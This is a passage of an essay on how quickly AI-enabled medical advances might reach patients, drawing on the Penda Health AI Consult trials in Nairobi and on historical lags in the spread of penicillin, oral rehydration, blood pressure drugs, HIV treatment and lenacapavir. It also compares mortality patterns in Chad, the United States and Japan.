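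Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI will automate science before it automates most other jobs. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require abstract reasoning alone. Many of the others involve handling tissue samples, using laboratory equipment or directing studies of patients. AI's recent proofs in mathematics do not contradict this, because proving theorems requires no laboratory work. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI that can run a medical laboratory will arrive at about the same time as AI that can do much of the work of a health service. They are therefore far more optimistic about delivery than Narayanan and Kapoor.

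### What it takes to reach a patient

Reach is the share of potential beneficiaries who get a treatment and use it properly. For example, someone with high blood pressure may have to get to a clinic, be diagnosed, receive the right prescription, find the pills in stock at an affordable price, and keep taking them. If 80 percent of the patients at each step get through it, only 33 percent end up properly treated. An AI tool that raised correct prescribing from 80 to 95 percent would raise reach to 39 percent.

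The gain would be even smaller if another step were much worse. If only 20 percent of patients could get the pills, the same improvement in prescribing would raise reach from 8 to 10 percent. Supply would be the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however much the others improve.

*Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes Amodei's compressed 21st century seriously. It argues that if AI produced many cures in a few years, regulatory approval and distribution would become the main constraints, especially for the world's poorest people. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $10 to $30 million on preparing for such changes, including their effects on jobs and taxes in poorer countries.

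Its suggested projects include places to run clinical trials, drug regulators able to review more applications, and cheaper mobile phone access. Some of these take years to build, which is the reason to start before the cures exist. Coefficient Giving uses its regular grants, not this money, to support AI tools that improve health directly.

On this argument, delivery matters more as AI gets better at discovery, so the two views are less opposed than they appear. The call is a bet on what might happen, though, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it does not know which future to prepare for.

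Jacob Trefethen's work also combines the two. In an episode of *Hard Drugs*, a podcast from Works in Progress and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he and Saloni Dattani followed drugs from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery. They asked what it would take, besides algorithms, to eradicate diseases. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen has since described the OpenAI Foundation's plans to give six research institutions more than $100 million, partly to generate data and help design drugs. Funding discovery is reasonable in this case because no existing drug can stop Alzheimer's, so better delivery alone could not stop it either.

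### An AI assistant in Nairobi

The most direct evidence on whether AI can improve delivery comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who typically have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. A green light means it has found no problem, a yellow light comes with advice, and a red light comes with a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

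Penda had to work to get its staff to use AI Consult. An early version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60 percent of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. It also had to cut back the red warnings, which appeared so often in testing that officers risked ignoring them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group and 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that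 could easily be due to chance. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a mostly independent team that included three Penda staff, then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. The table gives the raw results.

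| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| *of whom* started treatment | 23 (17%) | 36 (24%) |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test | 74 of 1,447 (5%) | 92 of 1,578 (6%) |

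Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group, but Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

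Suppose AI lowers the treatment failure rate from 4 to 3 percent at a clinic with sicker patients and from 2 to 1 percent at a clinic with healthier ones. If 900 of the 1,000 patients with AI go to the first clinic and 900 of the 1,000 patients without it go to the second, treatment fails for 28 patients with AI and 22 without it, even though AI helped at both clinics. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi. After adjustment, the plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

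The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. Only six patients in the trial died, so an effect on mortality would be much harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a one-fifth reduction in such rare deaths would take more than a million patients.

Officers with AI did keep better notes, and reviewers were considerably more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The model cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures exclude the cost of the record system, training and support.

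The results also help explain why better advice might not make patients healthier. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20 percent of the warnings and ignored 23 percent. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in 28 percent of cases. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but poor advice does not seem to have been the main problem.

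AI Consult also did little to improve the later steps in care. With or without it, only about 1 in 20 patients at risk of diabetes got a test, and fewer than a quarter of adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those adults may have needed a second blood pressure reading first.

Other clinics might gain more than Penda, which had used electronic records since 2017 and had already raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent through simple automatic reminders and other quality programs. A badly run clinic has more mistakes to correct. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions could save many of them, but the worst-run clinics may also be the least able to install the tool or act on its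 advice.

### Care without a clinician

AI Consult gave officers a second opinion but did not save them time. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI might have its biggest effect by giving more people timely access to care, perhaps by drafting notes or dealing with patients directly.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a trial led from Oxford, shows why giving patients a chatbot may not be enough. About 1,300 people in Britain read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

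When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35 percent of the time, and were no better than the comparison group at choosing where to go for help. They often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. People with real symptoms may also describe them differently from people reading a script. Still, the gap is a reason not to predict health benefits from a model's test scores.

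Utah is testing a more tightly controlled version of care without a doctor's visit. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

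This pilot treats acne, which isn't fatal, so it can't affect mortality. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That could matter more, because patients who run out of pills may stop treatment. AI prescribing can remove the need for an appointment, but patients still have to pay for the drugs and take them.

Horizon1000 is the largest planned test of AI in African primary care. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, which funded the Penda trial, announced it in January 2026, five months before that trial's results were published. They committed $50 million, or about $50,000 per clinic, to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

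Horizon1000 could also provide the evidence that the Penda trial could not. Its organizers could introduce the tools in a random order and compare clinics that already had them with clinics still waiting. This design would need more patients than a trial that randomized individuals, but the program would have more than enough. If each of its 1,000 clinics saw 20 patients a day, together they would see Mateen's 139,000 people in a week and a million in less than two months. Someone would also have to find out what happened to patients after they went home.

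### Better forecasts for an existing warning system

AI can help much faster when the means of delivery are already in place. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in the season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better than the center's official forecasts at five days.

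The center already had forecasters who could judge a new model against old ones, and broadcasters and emergency managers already passed its warnings on to the public. They could use an extra day's notice immediately. How many lives it saves still depends on whether people believe the warning and have a way to leave. A similar improvement in diagnosis would help much less in a town with no clinic.

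### Treatments that need less delivery

A good enough product can remove some of the steps between a discovery and a patient. In the blood pressure example, a single injection that lasted for life would end the need to keep taking pills and raise reach from 33 to 41 percent. If health workers could safely give it to everyone over a certain age, patients would not need a diagnosis or a prescription either, which would leave only two steps and raise reach to 64 percent. Amodei hopes for a one-dose malaria vaccine for the same reason.

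Smallpox vaccination came close to this ideal. Sweden hardly needed doctors to deliver it, but still depended on the parish clergy and a royal order. A simple treatment reduces the need for skilled staff more than the need for organization.

Capable AI might supply some of that organization. Barnett and colleagues imagine an AI workforce that handles engineering, quality control, administration and the construction of medical facilities. AI could also plan deliveries so that clinics do not run out of drugs, or talk to parents who are unsure about a vaccine. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against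 their own interests.

That result does not quite refute the prediction, since people may be glad to have donated. This may not matter for health, because vaccination is usually in people's own interest, which should make persuasion easier. But getting a child vaccinated may cost a parent a day's wages, whereas agreeing to donate takes only a moment.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's usefulness lie outside the AI, in regulations, institutions and agreements between people, so a more capable system cannot simply overcome them. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are well known. The reply is more convincing for money and legal authority than for planning or paperwork, which AI can increasingly do. An AI administrator at Penda could easily notice how few patients at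 risk of diabetes were being tested, but if the reason was cost, someone would still have to pay for the tests.

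## How long past discoveries took to reduce deaths

Amodei thinks that good medicines usually get used once they exist. His critics think delivery takes a separate effort, which can fail. We can roughly test these views by counting the years from the first clear evidence that each past discovery worked until half of the people who could benefit were getting it.

The count leaves out the time it took to produce that evidence. Penicillin, for example, spent 13 years in the laboratory before Oxford scientists first tried it on a dying patient in 1941.

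| Discovery | Evidence or first large use | Years to reach half, rich countries | Years to reach half, poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated city water | 1908 | 6 (US waterworks customers) | Unknown |
| Penicillin | 1941 | About 4 (general sale in the US) | Unknown |
| Blood pressure drugs | 1967 | About 20 for treatment, 40 for control (US) | Not reached by 2019 |
| Oral rehydration | 1968 | No comparable data | Not reached by 2018 |
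| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | About 2 (US patients in regular care) | 15 to 20 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 2020 | Under 1 | Not reached in the poorest |

The figures are approximate. For example, nobody recorded how many people needed penicillin, so the lag given for it ends when American pharmacies could first sell it freely.

The treatments that save the most lives have not always spread fastest. By 1914, more than half of American waterworks customers were drinking disinfected water, according to The New York Times' *How Humanity Gave Itself an Extra Life* (2021), but economists have since found that chlorine had little effect on total deaths. Oral rehydration could prevent most deaths from diarrhea, yet many children with diarrhea still don't receive it.

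### Oral rehydration

Oral rehydration, a drink of water, sugar and salt, can often replace a drip into a vein, which needs sterile equipment and trained staff. It works because the sugar helps the gut absorb the salt and water. A doctor in Dhaka found that the drink spared 80 percent of cholera patients from needing a drip, according to *Mapping geographical inequalities in oral rehydration therapy coverage*.

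Researchers showed in 1968 that oral rehydration solution, a drink of water, sugar and salts, could treat cholera. In 1971, cholera broke out in crowded camps for refugees from the Bangladesh war, and the physician Dilip Mahalanabis did not have enough intravenous drips. He gave patients the solution instead, and relatives often did the nursing. Under 4 percent of the patients died, compared with about 30 percent before he began using it.

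The World Health Organization (WHO) began promoting oral rehydration solution in 1978. *Systematic review of strategies to increase use of oral rehydration solution* cites an estimate that giving it to every child who needed it would cut deaths from diarrhea by 93 percent. Its use grew quickly at first, from 20 percent of children with diarrhea in 1986 to 35 percent in 1989, according to IndexMundi's *World* table of survey data.

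Progress then stopped. In a group of poorer countries that borrow from the World Bank partly on easy terms, coverage fell from 46 percent in 1989 to 36 percent in 2013 and was 37 percent in 2018, according to IndexMundi's *IDA blend* table. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* reports that use of the treatment fell in more than two-thirds of low- and middle-income countries after the first campaigns, even though people still knew about it.

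These surveys count packets and ready-made solutions but not drinks that parents mix at home, and some children recover without any treatment, so coverage among the sickest children may be higher. But much higher coverage is possible in a very poor country. In Sierra Leone, where treatment is free for children, about 85 percent of children with diarrhea receive rehydration therapy (Our World in Data, 2026).

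Cost and supply explain only part of the low coverage. Zachary Wagner and colleagues (2024) sent actors posing as the fathers of sick children to more than 2,000 health care providers in India. The providers' belief that patients did not want oral rehydration explained 42 percent of their failure to prescribe it, while lack of stock explained 6 percent and the profit from selling other drugs explained 5 percent. Providers probably believe this partly because the drink prevents dehydration without stopping the diarrhea, so it can seem not to work.

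### Blood pressure drugs and HIV treatment

In 1967, doctors at American veterans' hospitals reported a trial of drugs for severe high blood pressure in 143 men. Of these men, 27 on placebo had a serious complication, compared with 2 on the drugs. A second trial, in 1970, found that the drugs also helped men with less severe high blood pressure.

National surveys found that 31 percent of Americans with high blood pressure were taking drugs for it in the late 1970s, and 55 percent around 1990. But many took too little or skipped doses. The share whose blood pressure was under control did not reach half until around 2010, then fell to about 44 percent by 2017–18. Worldwide in 2019, fewer than half of people with high blood pressure were taking drugs for it and only about a fifth had it under control, according to the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international research network. Most of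 these drugs are old and cheap, but patients have to take them for life, for a condition they usually cannot feel.

HIV treatment spread much faster where people could get it. In 1996, researchers showed that a combination of three drugs could suppress the virus, and the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half the next year. Most American patients in regular care were taking the new drugs by early 1998.

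The same drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, far more than African health services could afford. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. Even so, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were getting treatment when President George W. Bush announced a large American aid program, PEPFAR, in January 2003. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had started the year before. Together they paid for drugs, clinics, laboratories and staff.

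By 2011, HIV treatment reached just over half of the people in low- and middle-income countries who were sick enough to qualify under the rules of the time. Doctors later learned that everyone with HIV should start treatment immediately, and by that standard, treatment did not reach more than half of the people who needed it worldwide until 2016. The delay was therefore 15 or 20 years, depending on the standard used.

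A lower price for HIV drugs was necessary but not sufficient to reduce deaths. South Africa's government doubted that HIV caused AIDS and held back treatment it could have provided. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that this caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

### Penicillin and Covid-19 vaccines

The Oxford team's first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, began to recover within hours. The team had so little penicillin that it recycled the drug from his urine, and he died when the supply ran out. According to The New York Times, the scientists then took their mold to an American government laboratory in Illinois. Researchers there grew it in a waste product of cornstarch manufacturing and found a much more productive strain on a rotting cantaloupe. Allied troops carried penicillin when they landed in Normandy in June 1944.

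American pharmacies could sell penicillin freely from 1945, after the wartime government had coordinated research, shared results between companies and bought the output. Doctors and patients needed little persuading to use the drug, but it did not spread without government help.

Covid-19 vaccines spread even faster. Pfizer and BioNTech announced in November 2020 that their vaccine worked, and about seven months later half of Americans had received a first dose. Governments helped by ordering hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so companies could start production during the trials.

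Poor countries had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. By the beginning of 2022, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose, and the share later leveled off at about a third. It stayed low partly because many people had already had Covid-19 by the time doses were plentiful, and because these countries have young populations with a lower risk of dying from it. But for older people, who had the most to gain, the vaccines often arrived after the worst waves.

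### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection from Gilead Sciences, protects people against HIV for six months. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received an older daily pill. In a second trial, mostly of gay and bisexual men, 2 of 2,179 people on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 9 of 1,086 on the pill. Many women in the first trial did not take their pills regularly, and an injection every six months avoids that problem.

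Gilead had licensed six other manufacturers to make cheap versions of lenacapavir, its injectable drug for preventing HIV, by the end of 2024, according to AVAC's *Now What with Injectable LEN for PrEP*. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that the FDA approved the drug in June 2025 and that Eswatini received its first doses five months later. In a statement republished by the University of Liverpool, Gilead said this was the first time a new HIV medicine had reached sub-Saharan Africa in the same year as its American approval.

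The American list price of the HIV-prevention injection was $28,218 a year. Generic versions are due to cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027, according to Briefly's *Cheap supplies of HIV-prevention jab for poorer countries*. Until then, most African countries depend on doses that Gilead says it sells to donors at no profit. *Broader access urged for affordable HIV drug* reports that Gilead keeps that price confidential and that its licenses leave out some countries with high infection rates.

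By July 2026, nine African countries had received 191,620 doses of lenacapavir, about 14 percent of what they planned to give that year, and nearly 66,000 people had started the drug, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*. South Africa launched its program in June and had started 55,123 people on the drug by September 7, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

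Supply has been the main bottleneck. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses for the next injections of people who had already started, which left fewer for newcomers. Mozambique ran short of the drug and of supplies for the blood test required before starting it. In November, PBS News' *A new HIV-prevention drug is showing promising signs* (2026) described demand as far greater than supply in Uganda and elsewhere.

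American regulators approved a generic version of lenacapavir on November 2, and the first delivery had reached Zambia by November 25, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). But more doses will not remove every obstacle. In Kenya, sex workers and others at high risk often could not visit clinics during working hours, so health services sent mobile teams and trained people from those communities to find them. *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV* (Ruprecht, 2026) also reported doubts about whether the drug was reaching the areas that needed it most.

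Donors aim to reach at least three million people with lenacapavir by the end of 2028. The United Nations AIDS program had wanted 21.2 million people to be using some form of preventive HIV medicine by 2025. If that goal is taken as the number of people who could benefit, lenacapavir would reach about a seventh of them four years after its trials. It started much sooner in Africa than HIV treatment did, but it is not yet on course to quickly reach half of those who could benefit.

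### The 2025 aid cuts

Lenacapavir arrived just as donors were cutting the budgets for such programs. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency and canceled most of its programs. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research group in Seattle, estimated that health aid from all donors fell by 21 percent that year, to about $39 billion.

A model suggests that even a slow decline in aid could worsen health in Malawi, where donors paid for about 55 percent of health spending in 2018–19. *The potential impact of declining development assistance for health on population health* (Molaro, Revill and colleagues, 2025) simulated illnesses, clinic visits and the time health workers had for patients. It compared health spending that grew by 4.2 percent a year, in line with the economy, with spending that grew by only 1.1 to 2.6 percent because aid was shrinking. In the slower-growth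 scenarios, there were fewer health workers, and Malawians lost 7 to 16 percent more years of healthy life between 2019 and 2040.

The model assumes clinics never run out of medicines, so it could underestimate the harm if aid cuts also reduce supplies. It does not cover a sudden cut like the one in 2025.

Early evidence on the actual cuts is mixed. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation published a model-based projection that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Childhood vaccination held up better. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports that 90 percent of infants received a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025, one percentage point more than the year before. In a bad year, it may be easier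 to keep an established program running than to start a new one.

### Price and borrowing costs

Some health measures, such as waterworks and sewers, cost little per person but require a large payment at the start, so their spread depends on credit as well as price. Parliament required English and Welsh towns to provide both in 1875, but by 1885 only 40 percent had borrowed to invest in water and 64 percent in sewers. By 1903 the shares had risen to 55 and 80 percent. Some of the towns that had not borrowed for water bought it from private companies.

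In *Interest rates, sanitation infrastructure, and mortality decline in nineteenth-century England and Wales*, Chapman tested whether expensive loans had caused the delay. In 1887, a town near the low end of the market paid 3.5 percent interest and one near the high end paid 4.7 percent. A £10,000 loan repaid in equal annual installments over 30 years would cost £544 a year at the lower rate and £628 at the higher rate.

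When interest rates fell in the 1890s, towns that had already borrowed from a government loan board benefited less than others. They found it harder to get cheap private loans because lenders feared that the government would be repaid first if a town defaulted. Chapman used this difference to separate the effect of cheaper credit from the effect of a town wanting better sewers.

He estimated that the typical fall in interest rates, 0.6 percentage points, explained about 40 percent of the median town's investment in sanitation between 1887 and 1903, but only 13 percent of investment across all towns, because the largest towns had already built a great deal. In the median town, the investment reduced infant mortality in the summer months by about 20 percent. This last figure is uncertain, because a simpler comparison gave about 5 percent and one version of the main estimate was not statistically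 distinguishable from zero.

German towns were also slow to build waterworks, mostly because they lacked finance, according to *Water, Politics, and Disease* (Gallardo-Albarrán 2024). Over two-thirds of towns with more than 10,000 people had no waterworks in 1876, but almost 90 percent had one within twenty years. The paper also cites work by John Brown on towns in the Rhineland, where demand from industry and the cost to the typical voter influenced investment much more than measured health problems did. A town could therefore get clean water early because its textile mills needed it.

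### Staff, visible benefits and the number of decisions

Treatments spread more easily when people can see them working. Penicillin revived a dying man within hours. The benefit of a blood pressure pill is harder to see, because it prevents a stroke that the patient might never have had. With oral rehydration, parents can see the illness but not what the treatment is doing about it.

The need for trained staff also explains some delays, but not all. Oral rehydration takes far less skill than HIV treatment, yet HIV treatment has reached a larger share of the people who need it. This may be partly because donors paid for a permanent HIV service, with regular appointments and a reliable supply of drugs, whereas many oral rehydration campaigns ended.

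Discoveries also reduce deaths sooner when one decision can protect many people. A waterworks engineer could add chlorine for a whole city without asking each household to change its habits. Pasteurization took longer because dairies, shops and parents all had to accept it. Customers disliked the taste, and producers disliked the cost. In 1893 the department store owner Nathan Straus began selling pasteurized milk below cost in poor parts of New York. The city did not require pasteurization until 1912, and most other big American cities followed by the early 1920s.

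### Learning from other users

People also learn from neighbors who have already adopted a practice. *Technology Adoption, Mortality, and Population Dynamics* (Hejkal, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2024) models the mortality decline based on this idea. Everyone in the model has either old health habits or modern ones, such as boiling water and washing hands with soap, and people with modern habits are less likely to die at every age. People with old habits can spend time and money trying to change, and they are more likely to succeed when more of the people around them already have modern habits.

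In a simplified version, suppose that each person with old habits has a yearly chance of changing equal to a tenth of the share who are already modern:

new adopters each year = 0.1 × share already modern × share not yet modern

When 2 percent of people are modern, about 0.2 percent of the population becomes modern in a year, because there are few people to learn from. When half of people are modern, the figure is 2.5 percent. At 95 percent it falls to about 0.5 percent, because few people are left to change. Adoption is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again, following an S-shaped curve.

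Each person who adopts a new practice also makes it easier for others to adopt it, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding. People therefore adopt more slowly than would be best for everyone, which is an argument for subsidizing the first users.

Hejkal and his coauthors fitted the model to child mortality in Sweden from 1755 to 2015. The model also reproduced the main trends in adult death rates and life expectancy, which they had not used to fit it. When they held incomes in the model at their 1755 level, 86 percent of the fall in the overall death rate still occurred.

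These results show that learning from others could have produced a decline like Sweden's, but not that it did. Nobody measured how many Swedes had modern habits in 1755, so Hejkal and colleagues chose the starting share, 1.8 percent, to fit the death rates. The main version of their model also uses the survival rates of 2018 to represent modern habits, which assumes that people in 1755 could have reached those rates by copying their neighbors. That assumption leaves almost no role for later discoveries, although the model can also fit the years before 1930 without the survival rates of the antibiotic era.

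Use of oral rehydration fell in many countries once the campaigns promoting it ended. The model also doesn't allow for this, because in it people who adopt a modern habit never give it up, and their children inherit it.

### Whether good medicines get used

Amodei's claim best fits penicillin, Covid-19 vaccines in rich countries and HIV treatment in the United States. People feared the diseases involved, the benefits appeared quickly, and governments or insurers usually paid. But two of the three interventions came into wide use quickly only because governments made an enormous effort.

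Blood pressure drugs are the strongest evidence against him, because they took decades to reach most patients even in a rich country with plenty of doctors. They may also be the best guide to some of the medicines he expects from AI. People who feel well might have to take a pill for years to prevent Alzheimer's disease, as many do to control their blood pressure. A cure for an advanced cancer would probably spread much faster.

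His guess that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years looks optimistic. HIV treatment took at least 15 years to reach half of those who needed it, and oral rehydration and Covid-19 vaccines never reached half. Lenacapavir shows that the wait for the first doses can shrink from years to months when companies license generics early and donors place orders in advance. Reaching half of the people at risk still depends on money that donors may not provide.

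These cases are all famous, so they are an unreliable sample. A treatment that worked in one hospital and then disappeared has no lag to measure, and few people remember it. Oral rehydration could easily have disappeared too. A few doctors in India, Iraq and the Philippines recommended it in the 1950s and 1960s, but it remained a fringe idea until the refugee crisis of 1971. If many useful treatments did disappear, medicine's record is worse than the table suggests.

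The bias could also be toward long delays. Writers remember oral rehydration partly because the delay was so shocking, while hundreds of modest improvements may have replaced older drugs within a few years without attracting attention. A fairer test would follow, for several decades, every treatment that succeeded in a large trial in a given year. It would also have to identify the treatments that later trials found useless or harmful, since adopting those slowly protected patients.

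## Which deaths remain, and what removing them would add

How much new treatments lengthen lives depends on who is still dying and from what, however quickly the treatments arrive. Most of the historical decline in mortality came from fewer children dying of infections. Such deaths are still common in the poorest countries, so the history applies fairly directly there. In rich countries they have almost disappeared, and most people who die are old.

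### Deaths in Chad and the United States

In 2023, Chad had one of the lowest life expectancies in the world and Japan one of the highest, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025).

| | Chad | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 58.0 | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| Deaths before age 5, per 1,000 births | 104 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
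| Children under 5 as a share of all deaths | 47% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance of dying between 15 and 59, women | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| Chance of dying between 15 and 59, men | 31% | 15% | 7% |

Children make up a large share of deaths in Chad partly because the country has so many children. Each child's risk of dying is also about 16 times as high as in the United States. Chad registers few deaths, so its figures rely heavily on surveys and statistical models.

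If no child died before age five, and the children saved then faced the same risks as everyone else, life expectancy would rise by six to seven years in Chad but by only about half a year in the United States. The United States has already achieved nearly all of the reduction in child deaths that drove the historical decline in mortality. According to figures from Xu and colleagues, 76 percent of the Americans who died in 2024 were 65 or older, and only 7 percent were under 45.

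The causes of death differ just as much between low-income and high-income countries. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) reports that seven of the ten leading causes in low-income countries in 2023 were communicable, a category that includes infections and conditions of pregnancy, birth and poor nutrition. Pneumonia and similar lung infections were the leading cause. Diarrhea fell from first place in 2000 to fifth in 2023, and the number of deaths from it fell by about half. In high-income countries, the three leading causes were heart disease, stroke and dementia.

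Many countries fall between these extremes. In lower-middle-income countries, deaths from heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease roughly doubled between 2000 and 2023, and these diseases are now the top three causes of death. Deaths from diabetes more than tripled. Health services there increasingly need to deliver lifelong treatment as well as vaccines, and the slow spread of blood pressure drugs shows how hard that can be.

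### Deaths that existing tools could prevent

About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, according to United Nations estimates in WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Proven, low-cost measures and good health care could have prevented most of these deaths, though the UN does not give an exact share.

Senegal, which is also poor, gives a rough idea of what is possible in Chad. In Senegal, 43 of every 1,000 children die before age five, compared with 104 in Chad. At Senegal's rate, about 55,000 fewer children would die in Chad each year, which is more than a quarter of all deaths there. At Sri Lanka's rate of 8.5, about 87,000 fewer would die, or more than two-fifths of all deaths. But Senegal is richer and more peaceful than Chad, so better delivery of health care alone might not bring Chad's rate down to Senegal's.

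Some of the remaining child deaths are harder to prevent than those vaccines have already prevented. Nearly half of the children who die before age five are newborns. Complications of premature birth cause 36 percent of newborn deaths, and complications during labor cause 21 percent. Preventing these deaths takes skilled staff and equipment at all hours. Malaria is the leading cause of death after the first month, and drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes are making it harder to control. New discoveries could therefore help even in countries where existing tools could prevent most child deaths.

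*Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (Bor, Raquib and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 905,159 fewer Americans would have died in 2022, or 28 percent of all US deaths that year, if Americans of each age and sex had died at the average rates of 17 other rich countries. Covid-19 still inflated that figure. An earlier study by the same group found 705,331 excess deaths in 2023, or 23 percent of the total, according to Boston University.

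The table shows some of the causes in 2022. The last column divides the years of life lost by the number of excess deaths.

| Cause | Excess American deaths | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other circulatory diseases | 358,573 | 17 |
| Dementia and other mental and nervous disorders | 179,116 | 11 |
| Diabetes, kidney and metabolic diseases | 114,538 | 19 |
| Drug poisoning | 93,504 | 39 |
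| Covid-19 | 93,291 | 19 |
| Transport accidents | 37,166 | 38 |
| Homicide | 22,911 | 47 |
| Cancers other than lung cancer | −39,052 | – |

The figure for dementia is probably too high. The United States recorded 116,522 fewer deaths than expected under "symptoms, signs, and ill-defined conditions," with the largest difference among people over 85. American doctors may write "dementia" where doctors elsewhere write something vaguer. If this explained the whole difference, the excess from dementia would fall to about 63,000.

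Lack of medical knowledge does not explain why the United States has higher death rates than other wealthy countries. In Boston University's *Why Does the US Have Higher Death Rates than Other Wealthy Nations?*, Jacob Bor points out that countries with the same or worse access to advanced medical technology do far better. Screening and treatment matter a great deal for cancers other than lung cancer, and the United States does slightly better than its peers on these. It does much worse on deaths related to diet, drugs, cars and guns.

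Figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also suggest that prevention matters more than treatment. The OECD counts a death before age 75 as preventable if public health measures could have stopped the illness or injury, and as treatable if timely care could have saved the patient. The United States has 217 preventable and 95 treatable deaths per 100,000 people. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland each have fewer than 140 of the two kinds combined.

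If Americans had Japan's death rates, they would live 5.6 years longer on average, without any new discovery. But they could not reach those rates quickly. About 42 percent of Americans are obese, compared with 5 percent of Japanese, according to PRB's *Progress Stalled*, by the demographer Jennifer Dowd. Nobody knows how to reverse that across a whole country through diet and exercise. New weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which are themselves a discovery, might close part of a gap that other countries avoided by living differently.

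### Why further gains are harder

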